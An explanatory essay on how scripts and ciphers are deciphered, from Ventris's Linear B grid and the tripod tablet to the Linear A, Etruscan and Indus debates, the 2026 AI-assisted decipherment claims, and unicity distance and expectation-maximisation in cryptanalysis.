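Signs in the same row of the grid should share a consonant, and signs in the same column should share a vowel. The grid didn't show which consonants and vowels these were.

### Sounds from Cyprus and Crete

Ventris tried to guess the sounds, mostly by comparing the endings with Etruscan ones, and got most of the consonants wrong. The script of ancient Cyprus was more useful. Scholars had deciphered it in the 1870s using bilingual inscriptions, and a few of its signs look like Linear B signs.

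Resemblance was an unreliable guide, however. John Myres, who edited the Knossos tablets, matched 32 signs with Cypriot ones and got only 11 right or nearly right. Evans once rejected a correct match because he was sure that the language wasn't Greek. He saw that two signs next to drawings of small horses without manes looked like Cypriot *po* and *lo*, and *polos* is Greek for "foal".

Comparison with the Cypriot script gave scholars a mistaken distributional argument that Linear B was not Greek. Many Greek words end in *s*, which Cypriot scribes wrote with the sign *se*, but the similar sign in Linear B hardly ever ends a word. The scholars were right about the distribution, but they assumed that both scripts had the same spelling rules, when Linear B scribes left the final *s* out.

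Ventris got further help from guessing that the short forms in Kober's triplets were names of Cretan towns and the longer ones were adjectives, like *Athens* and *Athenian*. The words appeared with many different goods, often in a fixed order, much as town names do in the accounts from Ugarit.

Ventris looked for Amnisos, the harbour of Knossos, which Homer mentions. A syllabary would spell it something like *a-mi-ni-so*. Ventris thought that sign 08 was *a*, because it begins so many words. He also thought that row VIII had the consonant *n*, because sign 06 looks like Cypriot *na*, and that column I had the vowel *i*, because sign 37 looks like Cypriot *ti*. Sign 30, where that row and column meet, should then be *ni*, and the name should have the form 08-?-30-?. The only suitable word he found was 08-73-30-12, the short form in the triplet above.

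The grid already had signs 73 and 30 in the same column, as the readings *mi* and *ni* require. If 12 was *so*, column II had the vowel *o*, which made 52 *no*. Sign 70 was also in that column, so another common word, 70-52-12, read *?o-no-so*. This was surely *ko-no-so*, or Knossos. The match is impressive because Ventris had put all three signs in one column before he thought of the name.

The same part of the grid could now be read as follows:

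| | *i* | *o* | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***s*** | 41 *si* | 12 *so* | 31 *sa* |
| ***n*** | 30 *ni* | 52 *no* | 06 *na* |
| ***m*** | 73 *mi* | 15 *mo* | 80 *ma* |
| ***k*** | | 70 *ko* | |

Two names and the Cypriot clues had fixed the values of ten signs, five of which appear in neither name. Palaima quotes Ventris calling this a "chain reaction". It also made random guessing much harder, because a wrong value would spread through the grid in the same way.

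### Greek

The names didn't settle what language the tablets were in, since many Greek towns have names from an older language. But the longer forms in the triplet now read *a-mi-ni-si-jo* and *a-mi-ni-si-ja*. Greek forms adjectives this way, as in *Amnisios* and *Amnisia*, if the spelling left off the final *s* of *Amnisios*.

The two forms of "total" then became *to-so* and *to-sa*, which fit Greek words for "so much" and "so many". The words for "boys" and "girls", 70-42 and 70-54, became *ko-wo* and *ko-wa*, close to the early Greek *korwos* and *korwa*. To get *ko-wo*, Ventris used his knowledge of Greek to correct a mistake in the grid, moving 42 into the *o* column in place of 10. With 10 as *u*, the words he had studied in November turned out to be Greek nouns ending in *-eus*.

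Ventris didn't expect the language to be Greek. In June 1952 he called his note on the Greek theory "a frivolous digression" and predicted that it would end in absurdities. Palaima criticises Chadwick's account for making the decipherment look inevitable, when Ventris had been trying to fit Etruscan values to the tablets until the last few months.

Within weeks Ventris had changed his mind, and he announced on BBC radio that the language was Greek. Chadwick, a lecturer in Greek at Cambridge, heard the broadcast and tried Ventris's sound values himself. In four days he found 23 plausible Greek words, some of which Ventris hadn't noticed. Knowing the related language helps computers too. Language Log's *Toward the decipherment of Harappan* describes a 2019 algorithm that matched 67.3% of Linear B words with their Greek equivalents after researchers supplied it with Greek words.

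### The tripod tablet

Ventris's decipherment was still open to doubt because it depended on loose spelling rules. Linear B scribes left out *l*, *m*, *n*, *r* and *s* at the end of a syllable, and used the same signs for *k*, *g* and *kh*. Critics complained that a single sign could stand for as many as seventy different syllables, which might let a determined reader find Greek in almost any text.

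In 1952 Blegen dug up more tablets at Pylos, and the following spring he tried Ventris's sound values on one about pots. Greek speakers called a pot's handles "ears".

| Word, with Ventris's values | Meaning in Greek | Drawing beside it |
|---|---|---|
| *ti-ri-po-de* | two tripods | A three-legged cauldron and the number 2 |
| *qe-to-ro-we* | four-eared | A pot with four handles |
| *ti-ri-jo-we* | three-eared | A pot with three handles |
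| *a-no-we* | without ears | A pot with no handles |

This was a held-out test, because Ventris had settled these values without seeing the tablet. When Blegen applied them, the resulting words could be checked against the drawings. Loose spelling rules might produce a Greek word for a pot by chance, but they wouldn't make the words change correctly with the number of handles. Some critics suggested that Ventris had secretly used the tablet to build his decipherment. Blegen replied that its fragments were excavated in the same weeks that Ventris was writing his note on Greek, and that nobody could read them until they had been cleaned.

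The tablet also helped to explain the sign for "and". *Qe-to-ro-we* begins with sign 78, which Ventris had translated as "and" from its position in lists. In June 1952 he had counted this sign against the Greek theory, because the classical Greek word is *te*. But *te* and *tessares*, "four", both began with a *kw* sound in an earlier form of the language. Latin kept that sound in *-que* and *quattuor*. In a Greek dialect as old as that of the tablets, both words should therefore be written with the same initial sign, as they are here.

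A few things on the tablet didn't fit the decipherment. No known Greek word clearly matches *qe-to*, the name of a type of jar, and one adjective is in the form used for two pots although the number given is 1. Chadwick attributes the second problem to a scribe's mistake. That is plausible, but the same explanation could be used to defend a wrong decipherment, so it matters that the drawings confirm so many of the other words.

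### The doubters

Most specialists soon accepted the decipherment, but a few did not. In 1956 A. J. Beattie, professor of Greek at Edinburgh, objected that the words that made sense might be the ones Ventris had used to find the signs' sound values. Chadwick answered that the values also had to work in other words. Suppose Ventris had started from *to-sa pa-ka-na*, "so many swords". The same signs give *pa-sa*, "all", and *ka-sa-to*, the name Xanthos, and wrong values would be unlikely to keep producing Greek words and names.

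Another critic, Young, wrote in 1965 that an Oxford scholar had amused himself at dinner by using Ventris's rules to turn his colleagues' names into those of Greek gods. Palaima tried this with the names of Young and five other sceptics and couldn't turn any of them into a god's name, though six names are too few to prove much.

Chadwick found a better answer in 1955, when he discovered a missing piece of the tablet on which Evans had seen *po-lo*. The piece had the words *i-qo* and *o-no* in front of drawings of horse-like animals, and the Greek for "horse" and "ass" is *hippos* and *onos*. A reader with enough freedom in interpreting the signs can find some Greek words in any list, but it is much harder to find words that match the animals drawn beside them.

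### What was in the grid before the sounds?

We can also check Ventris's grid of February 1952 against the accepted values. Without the signs he bracketed as doubtful, nine of the fifteen consonant rows have at least three signs. Those nine rows contain 33 signs, and only three are in the wrong row. But he had guessed the right consonant, or nearly the right one, for just six of the fifteen rows, so he knew much more about which signs shared a consonant than about how they sounded.

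A rough calculation shows how much a grid can contribute. If a script has 75 signs, one for each combination of 15 consonants and 5 vowels, a reader who already knows which consonants and vowels to expect can still match signs to syllables in 75! ways, or about 10¹⁰⁹. With a complete and correct grid, the reader only has to match consonants to rows and vowels to columns, which can be done in 15! × 5! ways, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁴. The grid eliminates nearly all the possibilities but provides no reason to prefer any of those that remain.

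For example, someone could swap *m* and *n* throughout Ventris's grid. The rows and columns would be just as consistent, and Amnisos would become *a-ni-mi-so*. To rule this out, Ventris needed to know something about Cyprus or the towns of Crete.

The grid contained no meanings either. It related 08-73-30-12 to two longer words without showing that any of them had to do with a town. The meanings Ventris did have at that stage, such as "total" and "boys or girls", came from drawings, numbers and the layout of the lists. Adding the sounds made the tablets intelligible only because scholars already knew Greek, an advantage they don't have with Linear A.

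## What happens when no outside clue is available?

Scholars can pronounce most of Linear A and all of Etruscan, but unlike Linear B, neither turned out to be in a familiar language or even a close relative of one. They have therefore had to look for meanings in other ways. For the signs of the Indus civilization, they don't know even the sounds, and some doubt that the signs ever stood for words.

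### Linear A and the word for "total"

Scribes on Crete used Linear A from about 1800 to 1450 BC. According to AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), it shares 60 syllable signs with Linear B. Scholars assume these signs mostly kept their sounds when Greek-speaking scribes adopted the script.

The numerals in the accounts are easy to read. One tablet from Hagia Triada in southern Crete lists seven words with the numbers 12, 12, 6, 24, 5, 3 and 4, and then the word *ku-ro* with their sum, 66, so *ku-ro* must mean something like "total". The same word appears next to sums on other tablets, though not every scribe added correctly. On one tablet the entries add up to 131, but the figure after *ku-ro* is 130½. A longer word, *po-to-ku-ro*, appears where a scribe combined several totals, and probably means "grand total".

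Arithmetic is a good anchor because sums come out the same in every language. But it doesn't show what the other seven words on the tablet mean, because the numbers listed with them would add up to 66 whether the words named people, villages or workshops.

The sound of *ku-ro* doesn't reveal the language either. The American scholar Cyrus Gordon, who argued in the 1950s that Linear A was Semitic, compared *ku-ro* with the Semitic word *kull*, "all". But if Linear A spelling was as loose as that of Linear B, which doesn't distinguish *l* from *r* or *k* from *g*, then *ku-ro* could stand for *kul*, *kuro*, *gulo* and several other words. With so many possible readings, a match in some language is likely. Few specialists accepted Gordon's theory.

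The surviving texts also provide little evidence of grammar. Most of the roughly 1,400 texts, which contain about 7,400 signs in all, are lists of names and goods. The main exceptions are short religious inscriptions, many of them on stone offering vessels, that repeat the same formula at several sanctuaries. A reader can see which words in the formula stay the same from site to site and which change their form. But no numbers or drawings accompany these words, so nothing like the sum of 66 shows what any of them means.

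### Etruscan and the dice

Scholars of Etruscan have over 10,000 inscriptions, written in an alphabet that the Etruscans adapted from Greek. After many failed attempts to match Etruscan words with those of other languages, they turned to the combinatorial method. They compare the texts with one another and with the objects they are inscribed on, and work out what a word must mean for all of these texts to make sense.

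Epitaphs are the easiest case. On Etruscan tombs, *avils* often stands next to a numeral, which suggests "of years". The word *clan* links a man's name to his parents' names, so it means "son". *Turce* appears on bronze figures left in sanctuaries, and means "gave". The method works because a reader already knows roughly what people write on a tomb or a gift to a god. It has been less successful with the longest Etruscan text, a ritual calendar on linen later cut into strips to wrap an Egyptian mummy. Many of its approximately 1,200 legible words occur nowhere else.

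The limits of the method are clearest in the words for the first six numbers. A pair of ivory dice has words on the faces instead of dots: *thu*, *zal*, *ci*, *huth*, *mach* and *sa*. Scholars agree that *thu*, *zal* and *ci* are one, two and three. For *ci* there is a near-translation, on gold tablets from the port of Pyrgi whose Phoenician text mentions three years. The other three words must be four, five and six in some order. The arrangement of the faces fits two solutions:

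| Opposite faces | If opposite faces add up to seven | If opposite faces differ by three |
|---|---|---|
| *thu* and *huth* | 1 and 6 | 1 and 4 |
| *zal* and *mach* | 2 and 5 | 2 and 5 |
| *ci* and *sa* | 3 and 4 | 3 and 6 |

*Mach* is five either way, but *huth* could be four and *sa* six, or the reverse. Opposite faces add up to seven on modern dice and many ancient ones, which favours *huth* as six, but some Etruscan dice with dots have a different arrangement. Two other clues suggest that *huth* is four. A late Greek geographical dictionary gives *Hyttenia* as an old name for a district called Tetrapolis, "four cities", and an Etruscan tomb at Tarquinia has paintings of four demons, one of them labelled with a form of *huth*. Neither clue is strong, and scholars still disagree.

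One epitaph that gave a person's age in both words and numerals could settle this. More dice of the same kind wouldn't, because they would have the same ambiguity.

### Are the Indus signs writing?

People of the Indus civilization put rows of signs on seals, pots and small tablets, mostly between 2600 and 1900 BC. There is no bilingual text, and nobody knows which language or languages they spoke. Robinson (2015), in *Cracking the Indus Script*, counted more than 100 claimed decipherments since the 1920s. In the late 1960s, a Finnish team and a Soviet team that included Knorozov each announced that computer analysis of sign positions had proved the language belonged to the Dravidian family, which includes Tamil, and even Chadwick was briefly convinced.

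*The Collapse of the Indus-Script Thesis* (Farmer, Sproat and Witzel, 2004) reports this episode and argues that the whole search was a mistake because the signs didn't record speech. Its main evidence is how short the texts are. Of the 4,000 to 5,000 inscribed objects, fewer than one in a hundred has as many as ten signs. The average is 4.6, and the longest text on a single surface has 17. Scholars at the time knew only 21 or 22 Linear Elamite texts, but most were longer than the longest Indus inscription.

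The usual explanation for the lack of long Indus texts was that scribes wrote them on palm leaves or cloth, which have rotted. Farmer and colleagues answer that every other society known to have written on perishable materials also left long texts on stone, pottery or other durable materials. This is a strong argument that long Indus texts never existed, but a weaker argument that the Indus had no writing at all, since a society could have used a script only for names and titles.

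Their second argument is about repetition. The 20 most common Indus signs, out of 417, account for over half of all occurrences in the corpus. In a script that spells out sounds, common signs should often repeat within a text. But ten of these 20 either never repeat within an inscription or do so in only one.

Short texts alone don't explain why signs so rarely repeat within an inscription. If a sign makes up 2% of all occurrences and scribes place it at random, it should appear twice in about ten of the 2,905 inscriptions in the standard catalogue. Signs with fixed places in a formula would rarely repeat, but seals in a real script can have formulas too. Farmer and colleagues accept that in lists of names, a sign for a title or a god may appear only once per entry. Their evidence therefore counts more against signs that spell sounds than against signs for whole words.

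### Conditional entropy

The best-known reply came five years later. Rao, Yadav, Vahia and colleagues (2009), in *Entropic Evidence for Linguistic Structure in the Indus Script*, measured how much freedom there is in the choice of the next sign. Their measure, conditional entropy, is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) log *p*(*y* | *x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the frequency of sign *x*, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is how often sign *y* comes next after *x*. If every sign has only one possible successor, *H* is 0. If two successors are equally likely after every sign, *H* is 1 bit, with logarithms to base 2. It is highest when any sign can follow any other with equal probability.

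Languages fall between very rigid and very loose sequences, since grammar restricts the next word without fixing it. Rao and colleagues found that the Indus signs do too. Physics Today's *Statistically speaking Indus script is a language* reports that the Indus curve lay near those of natural languages, closest to Old Tamil's, and apart from those of both extremes.

Sproat objected that the middle of the range is easy to reach. He drew signs independently at random, with a few common and most rare, and the conditional entropy of the resulting sequence fell in the same band. Because each sign is drawn independently, the entropy is below the maximum only because some signs are more common than others, which makes the next sign easier to guess.

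Rao and his co-authors replied in *Rebuttal of Sproat, Farmer, et al.’s supposed “refutation”* that they had never claimed conditional entropy was sufficient to prove that signs encode language. They argued that it only made language more probable, alongside other evidence such as the arrangement of the signs in lines, which medieval heraldry lacks.

This is a reasonable defence, but it needs a number that neither side has. Evidence changes the odds that the signs record language by the ratio

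*P*(result | language) / *P*(result | no language)

Suppose 90% of scripts fall in the middle band, and so do 60% of emblem systems with similar texts. Finding an unknown system in that band would then shift even odds that it is a script only to three to two. If just 5% of emblem systems fell there, the odds would become eighteen to one. Researchers would need a fair sample of ancient emblem systems to tell which figure is closer to the truth, and few survive in large enough numbers.

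In *A Statistical Comparison of Written Language and Nonlinguistic Symbol Systems* (2014), Sproat assembled a larger set of nonlinguistic systems and proposed his own measure, the share of repeated signs that stand directly next to each other. This share is very small in ordinary writing because people seldom write the same word twice in a row. For the Indus signs it is 23 out of 40, which puts them with the nonlinguistic systems. Rao and others disputed this measure as well.

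### Testing several measures at once

A system that isn't writing might resemble the Indus signs on one measure by luck, so it makes sense to ask for a match on several. Nair (2026), in *How Non-Linguistic Is the Indus Sign System?*, tried this on 1,916 inscriptions. He measured the length of texts, the number of phrases that recur in different texts, the share of signs that occur only once, and how strongly common signs prefer the beginning, middle or end. He compared the results with computer-generated texts of two kinds, one modelled on heraldry and the other on administrative codes, and with seven real systems. Four of those systems appear here beside the Indus signs:

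| System | Average length | Signs that occur once | Preference for a position (0 to 1) | Recurring five-sign phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indus signs | 4.4 | 33% | 0.149 | 43 |
| Modern heraldic descriptions | 5.6 | 0% | 0.149 | 7,439 |
| Pictish stones (Scotland) | 3.6 | 45% | 0.162 | 3 |
| Kudurrus (Babylonian boundary stones) | 14.4 | 23% | 0.103 | 35 |
| Totem poles | 5.7 | 72% | 0.097 | 18 |

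None of the seven matched the Indus signs on every measure. The heraldic generator failed on all four. The administrative one came closer, and the only difference that appeared in nearly all of its settings was that it produced too many signs that occur once.

Nair doesn't claim to have settled the dispute, and the comparison has two limits. First, some of the measures depend on the size of the collection. There are nearly 52,000 heraldic descriptions, about 20 times as many as the Indus texts, so they were bound to have more recurring phrases and fewer signs that occur only once. Second, Nair didn't apply the measures to any known script. A collection of Egyptian or Sumerian seals might also fail to match the Indus profile, and until someone checks, the lack of a match among emblem systems isn't evidence that the Indus signs encode language.

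Nair's challenge to anyone who thinks the signs aren't writing was to build a system that reproduces the signs' statistics. Four months later, independent researcher Nikhil Raghavendra published a system designed for other measures used in the debate.

### An emblem system with meanings and no sounds

*On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment* (Raghavendra, 2026) describes an invented administration whose officials stamp seals with emblems. A seal can name a patron god and his or her titles, a guild, a rank within it, and goods with tally marks. It usually ends with a mark of validation. One text consists of the god Tortoise-Flood, the potters' guild, grain, a single tally and a closing sign. It records that a potter under that god's patronage is entitled to one measure of grain.

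Every text therefore has a meaning, which Raghavendra stored beside it, but no sign stands for a sound or a word. A reader could explain the grain text in any language, as they could a road sign. His program generated 3,000 texts using 419 signs. The more often a sign had already appeared, the more likely the program was to use it again, so a few signs are common and many are rare.

He then collected 54 statistical methods from the literature on the Indus signs and applied as many as he could. Some of the results were close:

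| Measure | Indus signs | Invented emblems |
|---|---|---|
| Average text length | about 4.5 | 4.6 |
| Signs needed to cover 80% of first positions | 82 | 39 |
| Signs needed to cover 80% of last positions | 23 | 10 |
| Difficulty of predicting a sign without context | 68.8 | 64.2 |
| Difficulty of predicting a sign from the one before | 26.7 | 25.8 |
| Share of repeated signs that are adjacent | 0.58 | 0.65 |

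Each prediction figure is the number of equally likely signs that would be as hard to guess. The conditional entropy of the emblems also fell between that of English letters and that of English words.

Raghavendra could explain each of these results from the rules of his program. There are fewer closing signs than opening ones because he gave the officials only a handful of validation marks. Knowing one sign makes the next easier to predict because each god has its own titles. He also reproduced a finding that Rao's group had interpreted as evidence that the Indus signs were adapted to new uses abroad. Inscriptions from West Asia have a low probability under a statistical model of texts from the Indus region, and so do the emblems from an invented trading post with two local gods.

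In 2010, Rob Lee and colleagues used another test, a statistical rule, to argue that the Pictish symbols were writing. The rule classified Raghavendra's emblems as syllabic writing, and it still classified them as writing after he had shuffled the signs within each text. It also classified sequences of English words as letters.

Raghavendra reports that the emblems match the Indus signs on every method he could score exactly. This result is weaker than it sounds, because there were only six such methods and none is a test of language that the Indus signs had passed. Two detect the direction of the texts, three are frequency models that fit neither collection, and the sixth is Sproat's measure, which correctly labels the emblems non-linguistic. The results that matter most to the dispute, such as those for conditional entropy and Lee's rule, come from his own reconstructions of methods whose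 published descriptions omit some details.

He acknowledges this and other limits. He built one system with the published statistics in front of him, so its resemblance to the Indus signs is not surprising. It still supports his main point, because a single counterexample is enough to refute the idea that only language produces these results. But it can't show how common such systems were, which is the number missing from Rao's argument. The invented administration is also not a theory of what the Indus signs meant.

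### Reading the emblems in three languages

Raghavendra also tried to decipher his own emblems, though he knew this was impossible. He took his method from a 2024 proposal that the Indus signs spell Sanskrit. A program assigned each sign a letter, which several signs could share, and adjusted the assignments so that as many texts as possible split completely into dictionary words. He ran it with English, Sanskrit and Tamil.

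| Share of texts that split into dictionary words | English | Sanskrit | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts used to find the letters | 83.0% | 88.1% | 67.7% |
| Texts held out from the search | 74.2% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| Letters assigned at random | 6.5% | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| Signs shuffled within each text, letters from the first row | 72.3% | 86.0% | 47.3% |

The texts contained no Sanskrit to find, but the program "read" 88% of them as Sanskrit, compared with 6% with random letters. It also "read" 61% of texts it had not used. Anyone who saw only the Sanskrit column might think the program had found something, but the English results were just as impressive.

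The method succeeds because it has so much freedom. The texts are only four or five signs long, the English dictionary has nearly 200,000 entries, and the program can give the most common signs the most useful letters. One text is a single sign for the god Ibex-Flood, and it counts as readable in English because the program gave that sign the letter *i*.

Even a held-out test isn't much protection against a false reading. When Raghavendra allowed looser Sanskrit spelling, including an optional *a* after consonants and extra grammatical endings, the program could split 93.2% of the held-out texts. The same common signs and short combinations recur in those texts, so letters that work in one half of the collection tend to work in the other. Six runs on different samples of texts exposed the problem. Each run read over 93.5% of the collection, but the runs agreed on only 9.3% of the letters.

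The 2024 proposal also argued that there was enough Indus text to identify a reading, using Shannon's measure of how much text a codebreaker needs. Raghavendra's emblems contain almost 22 times the required amount, although they have no hidden text to recover.

### Claims made with AI in 2026

Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer and amateur linguist, announced in June 2026 that he had deciphered Linear A and that its language was an early relative of Hebrew. He used the AI tool Claude Code to write programs that searched and compared the known inscriptions. The blogger who wrote the AI Clambake account knows him socially and reports that specialists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the work.

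Di Mino started from the religious formula. Its first word is *a-ta-i-?-wa-ja*, where the question mark stands for a sign that doesn't exist in Linear B. If the sign is *na*, the word contains *n-w-y*, the consonants of a Semitic root meaning "dwell". From there he proposed values for 40 signs and translations of 408 words.

This first step has the same problem as Raghavendra's experiment. The known signs supply *w* and *y*, and the decipherer is free to choose the consonant before them. Hebrew has verbs of the same pattern that mean "hope", "command", "join" and "drink one's fill", and any of these could belong in a prayer on an offering vessel. The formula already has an ordinary sign for *na*, in *u-na-ka-na-si*, so Di Mino has to suppose that two signs had the same value. Champollion made a similar assumption about *t* and was right, but he could test it on other royal names. The strongest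 evidence for Di Mino would be a text he did not use in his work that makes sense with his values, as the tripod tablet did with Ventris's. Di Mino says his readings solve some problems in Linear B. If specialists confirm this, it would be stronger evidence than the Hebrew parallels, because scholars can already read the surrounding texts.

On 24 November 2026 Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced that he and a collaborator could read nearly two-thirds of the Indus inscriptions. National Geographic reports that he had asked the AI model Claude to decipher them, and it replied that this was impossible without a Rosetta Stone. Raj pointed out that Linear B had been deciphered without one, and asked how.

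The method has less in common with Ventris's than this suggests. Ventris relied on changing word endings, and texts of five signs offer few of them. Raj assumed that most signs stand for whole words and that the seals contain names and titles, in a fixed pattern of opener, middle, count and closer. The AI identified what each sign seemed to depict, such as a fish, and looked up the corresponding words in Old Tamil, Sanskrit and the Munda languages of India. It judged that Tamil produced the most convincing names. Raj reports values for 150 signs, which make up 86% of the legible ones.

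As a control, Raj scrambled the signs and tried each language again, reasoning that a real reading should fail on scrambled seals. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't test whether the signs are language. Scrambling destroys any order the signs have, including the order of emblems on a seal, so a method that depends on order will do worse on scrambled signs even if they aren't language. Raghavendra's English reading fell from 83.0% to 72.3% when he shuffled his texts, although those texts had nothing to do with English.

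Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, tried a better control. He suspected that the method favoured any language with names that are easy to draw, so he ran Raj's code with Japanese, which nobody thinks the Indus people spoke. The code could read the same seal in Japanese too, and he concluded that Raj had not deciphered the script. Others also reported that the code failed their tests. Rao told National Geographic that scholars shouldn't dismiss new methods out of hand, but that these methods need rigour and peer review.

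Garlapati's result removes the main reason for believing the Tamil reading, which was that the names fit. It doesn't prove the reading wrong, because Tamil might still fit better than Japanese over the whole collection. A fair comparison would need name lists of similar size and variety.

### Tests for a reading

Raghavendra lists several criteria for a convincing decipherment. The decipherments that scholars accept met most of them, although few decipherers set out to do so.

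- **The decipherer fixes the values and spelling rules before trying them on new texts.** Ventris had done this when Blegen tried his values on the tripod tablet. Each rule that a decipherer adds afterwards makes a match easier to get. Farmer and colleagues point out that authors of Indus decipherments tend to publish only samples, which keeps the number of rules looking small.
- **The new texts could have shown the reading to be wrong.** Splitting a text into some dictionary words is too easy. It is much harder to get "four-eared" next to a pot with four handles.
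- **Other languages do clearly worse.** They need the same freedom in spelling and an equally large vocabulary. Someone should also run the method on texts that aren't language at all, and Raghavendra's emblems are now available for that.
- **Different samples of the texts lead to the same values.** Bauer and Dhorme came close to this with Ugaritic, since they worked separately and agreed on many signs.
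- **The reading predicts something outside the texts.** The revised Kushan values did this with the year 279.

The last test is the hardest to apply to the Indus signs, because so little accompanies them that could show what a text ought to say. The best hope may be a bilingual text from outside the region. Mesopotamian scribes mentioned trade with a land called Meluhha, which most scholars identify with the Indus civilization, and one surviving Mesopotamian seal belonged to an interpreter of its language. Someone could therefore have written a bilingual text, but archaeologists haven't found one.

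## Why can a cipher be broken by counting?

Codebreakers often read unfamiliar signs without a bilingual text, a name or a picture. In a simple substitution cipher, the writer replaces each letter of the alphabet with one other letter or sign throughout the message. This disguises the letters but preserves the pattern in which they occur.

Knight, Nair and colleagues (2006), in *Unsupervised Analysis for Decipherment Problems*, give this example:

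*cevzren cnegr qry vatravbfb uvqnytb qba dhvwbgr qr yn znapun*

The most frequent letters are *n* and *r*, with six occurrences each, followed by *b* and *v*, with five each. A solver who suspects Spanish knows that *e*, *a* and *o* are its most frequent letters, and that *de* and *la* are very common words. If *qr* is *de* and *yn* is *la*, then *qry* is *del*, another common word. A few more guesses produce the opening of *Don Quixote*, in which *n*, *r*, *b* and *v* stand for *a*, *e*, *o* and *i*.

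The anchor here is the solver's knowledge of Spanish, which is easy to overlook because it isn't a fact about any particular word in the message. Without that knowledge, the counts would be no more useful than those for *mip* and *tor*.

### How much text is enough?

In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how much enciphered text a solver needs before only one key gives a sensible message. This length is the unicity distance:

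*U* = *H*(*K*) / *D*

*H*(*K*) is the uncertainty about the key. If all keys are equally likely, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of keys. There are 26! ways to pair the letters of the alphabet with their substitutes, so *H*(*K*) is log₂(26!), or about 88.4 bits.

*D* is the redundancy of the language, which measures how predictable each letter is. If English writers chose letters at random, each letter would carry log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. Real English is much easier to guess and carries only about 1.5 bits per letter, so *D* is about 3.2. Pommerening's *Theoretical Security* uses these figures and gets 88.4 / 3.2 ≈ 27.6, so about 28 letters should be enough.

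The division works because wrong keys rarely produce English. There are about 2^(4.7*n*) strings of *n* letters, but only about 2^(1.5*n*) of them are sensible English, so a wrong key has roughly a 2^(−3.2*n*) chance of giving one. Multiplying by the number of keys shows how many false solutions to expect:

| Length of message | Wrong keys that give sensible English |
|---|---|
| 10 letters | about 10¹⁷ |
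| 20 letters | about 22 million |
| 28 letters | 0.4 |
| 40 letters | about 10⁻¹² |

These figures are estimates. The textbook *Cryptography* puts redundancy at 75% of the maximum, which would lower the number of letters needed to 25, and warns that the method may be inaccurate for short texts. *Information Theory* (2005), a set of course notes, notes that a 30-letter message contains only about 14 different letters, so the solver doesn't need the rest of the key. With a redundancy of 2.7 bits per letter, this lowers the number of letters needed from about 33 to 22.

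A writer can make the cipher harder to break by using several signs for each common letter, so that no sign stands out, which makes it a homophonic cipher. If it has *S* signs and any of them could stand for any letter, there are 26^*S* possible keys, and the unicity distance is 4.7*S* / 3.2, or about 1.5 letters per sign. That is about 130 letters for a cipher with 90 signs and about 230 for one with 155. If the writer never used a sign twice, the message would always be shorter than the unicity distance, and any text of the same length would fit it.

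The formula assumes that the solver knows the kind of cipher and has unlimited computing time. It also assumes that the solver knows the language, since *D* is a property of a particular language. Not knowing which of 80 familiar languages it is makes little difference, because this adds only log₂ 80, or 6.3 bits, which requires two more letters of text. But if nobody has statistics for the language, the formula has no value of *D* to use. That is why the unicity calculation for the Indus signs, which assumed a language, could not show that they had a hidden text.

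### Finding the key by expectation-maximisation

A computer that tried a billion keys a second would need about 13 billion years to go through all 26! of them, so solvers need a way of improving a partly correct key. Knight and colleagues treated the cipher as a noisy channel, as if someone had sent a message in ordinary English and the line had garbled it. For a ciphertext *c*, the program looks for the plaintext *p* with the highest value of

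*P*(*p*) × *P*(*c* | *p*)

*P*(*p*) is how probable the plaintext is in the language, which the researchers estimated from pairs of neighbouring letters in news articles. *P*(*c* | *p*) is the probability that this plaintext would turn into this ciphertext. It depends on a table of how likely each letter is to become each sign, and the program has to discover that table. It does so by expectation-maximisation:

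1. Start with a table in which every letter is equally likely to become any sign.
2. Use the table and the language statistics to calculate how probable each possible plaintext is.
3. Count how often each letter lines up with each sign, giving more weight to the more probable plaintexts.
4. Turn these counts into a new table, and return to step 2.

Suppose a language has only two words, *at* and *ta*, and its speakers use *at* three times as often as *ta*. The ciphertext is XY XY XY YX. The starting table gives *a* an equal chance of becoming X or Y, so the program uses only the word frequencies and gives each of the four words a 75% chance of being *at*. The expected number of times *a* lines up with X is then 2.25 in the three XY words and 0.25 in the single YX, or 2.5 out of 4. The probability that *a* becomes X therefore rises from 50% to 62.5%. With the new table, XY is more likely than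 before to be *at*, and YX is more likely than before to be *ta*. The next three rounds raise the probability that *a* becomes X to 79%, 94% and 99.6%.

If speakers used both words equally often, the probability would stay at 50% however long the program ran. The program can choose between the words only because it has information about the language from other texts.

Knight and colleagues tried the method on 417 enciphered letters from an English encyclopedia article. The program's first attempt had 68 errors and began "wecitherkent is the analysis of wocoments pritten in ancient buncquges". They reduced the errors to 10 without any more ciphertext, mostly by using better statistics for English, based on more text and on groups of three letters instead of two.

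They also used the program with almost no information about the language, to sort the letters of *Don Quixote* into two classes, which they hoped would be consonants and vowels. It separated the letters correctly but swapped the two labels. When they added some facts about how syllables work in human languages, it got the labels right too. Ventris's grid had also lacked labels.

To identify an unknown language, the researchers ran the program with statistics from 80 translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They then compared how well each language could account for the enciphered *Don Quixote*. These are five of the results:

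| Assumed language | Difficulty of predicting the ciphertext | Start of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 166.3 | *primera parte del ingenioso hidalgo* |
| Galician | 168.8 | *primera palte der ingenioso cidalgo* |
| Portuguese | 169.1 | *privera porte dal ingenioso didalgo* |
| Kurdish | 169.3 | *xwelawe berga mas estaneini hemestu* |
| English | 179.2 | *wizaris asive bec uitedundl pubsctl* |

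Spanish, the correct language, came first. But Kurdish came fourth, just behind Portuguese, even though its reading was nonsense. Some language will always come first in such a comparison, even if the right one isn't on the list, so a solver also has to check whether the top-ranked text makes sense.

### The Copiale cipher

The Copiale cipher is a handwritten book of 105 pages and about 75,000 characters. The only parts not in cipher are "Philipp 1866" and "Copiales 3". For *The Copiale Cipher* (2011), Knight, Megyesi and Schaefer transcribed 16 pages and found about 90 different signs, including ordinary Roman letters, accented letters and abstract symbols.

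They counted which signs came before and after each sign and compared these counts by cosine, the same measure that put *mip* close to *tor*. The unaccented Roman letters formed one group, and the five vowels with circumflexes formed another.

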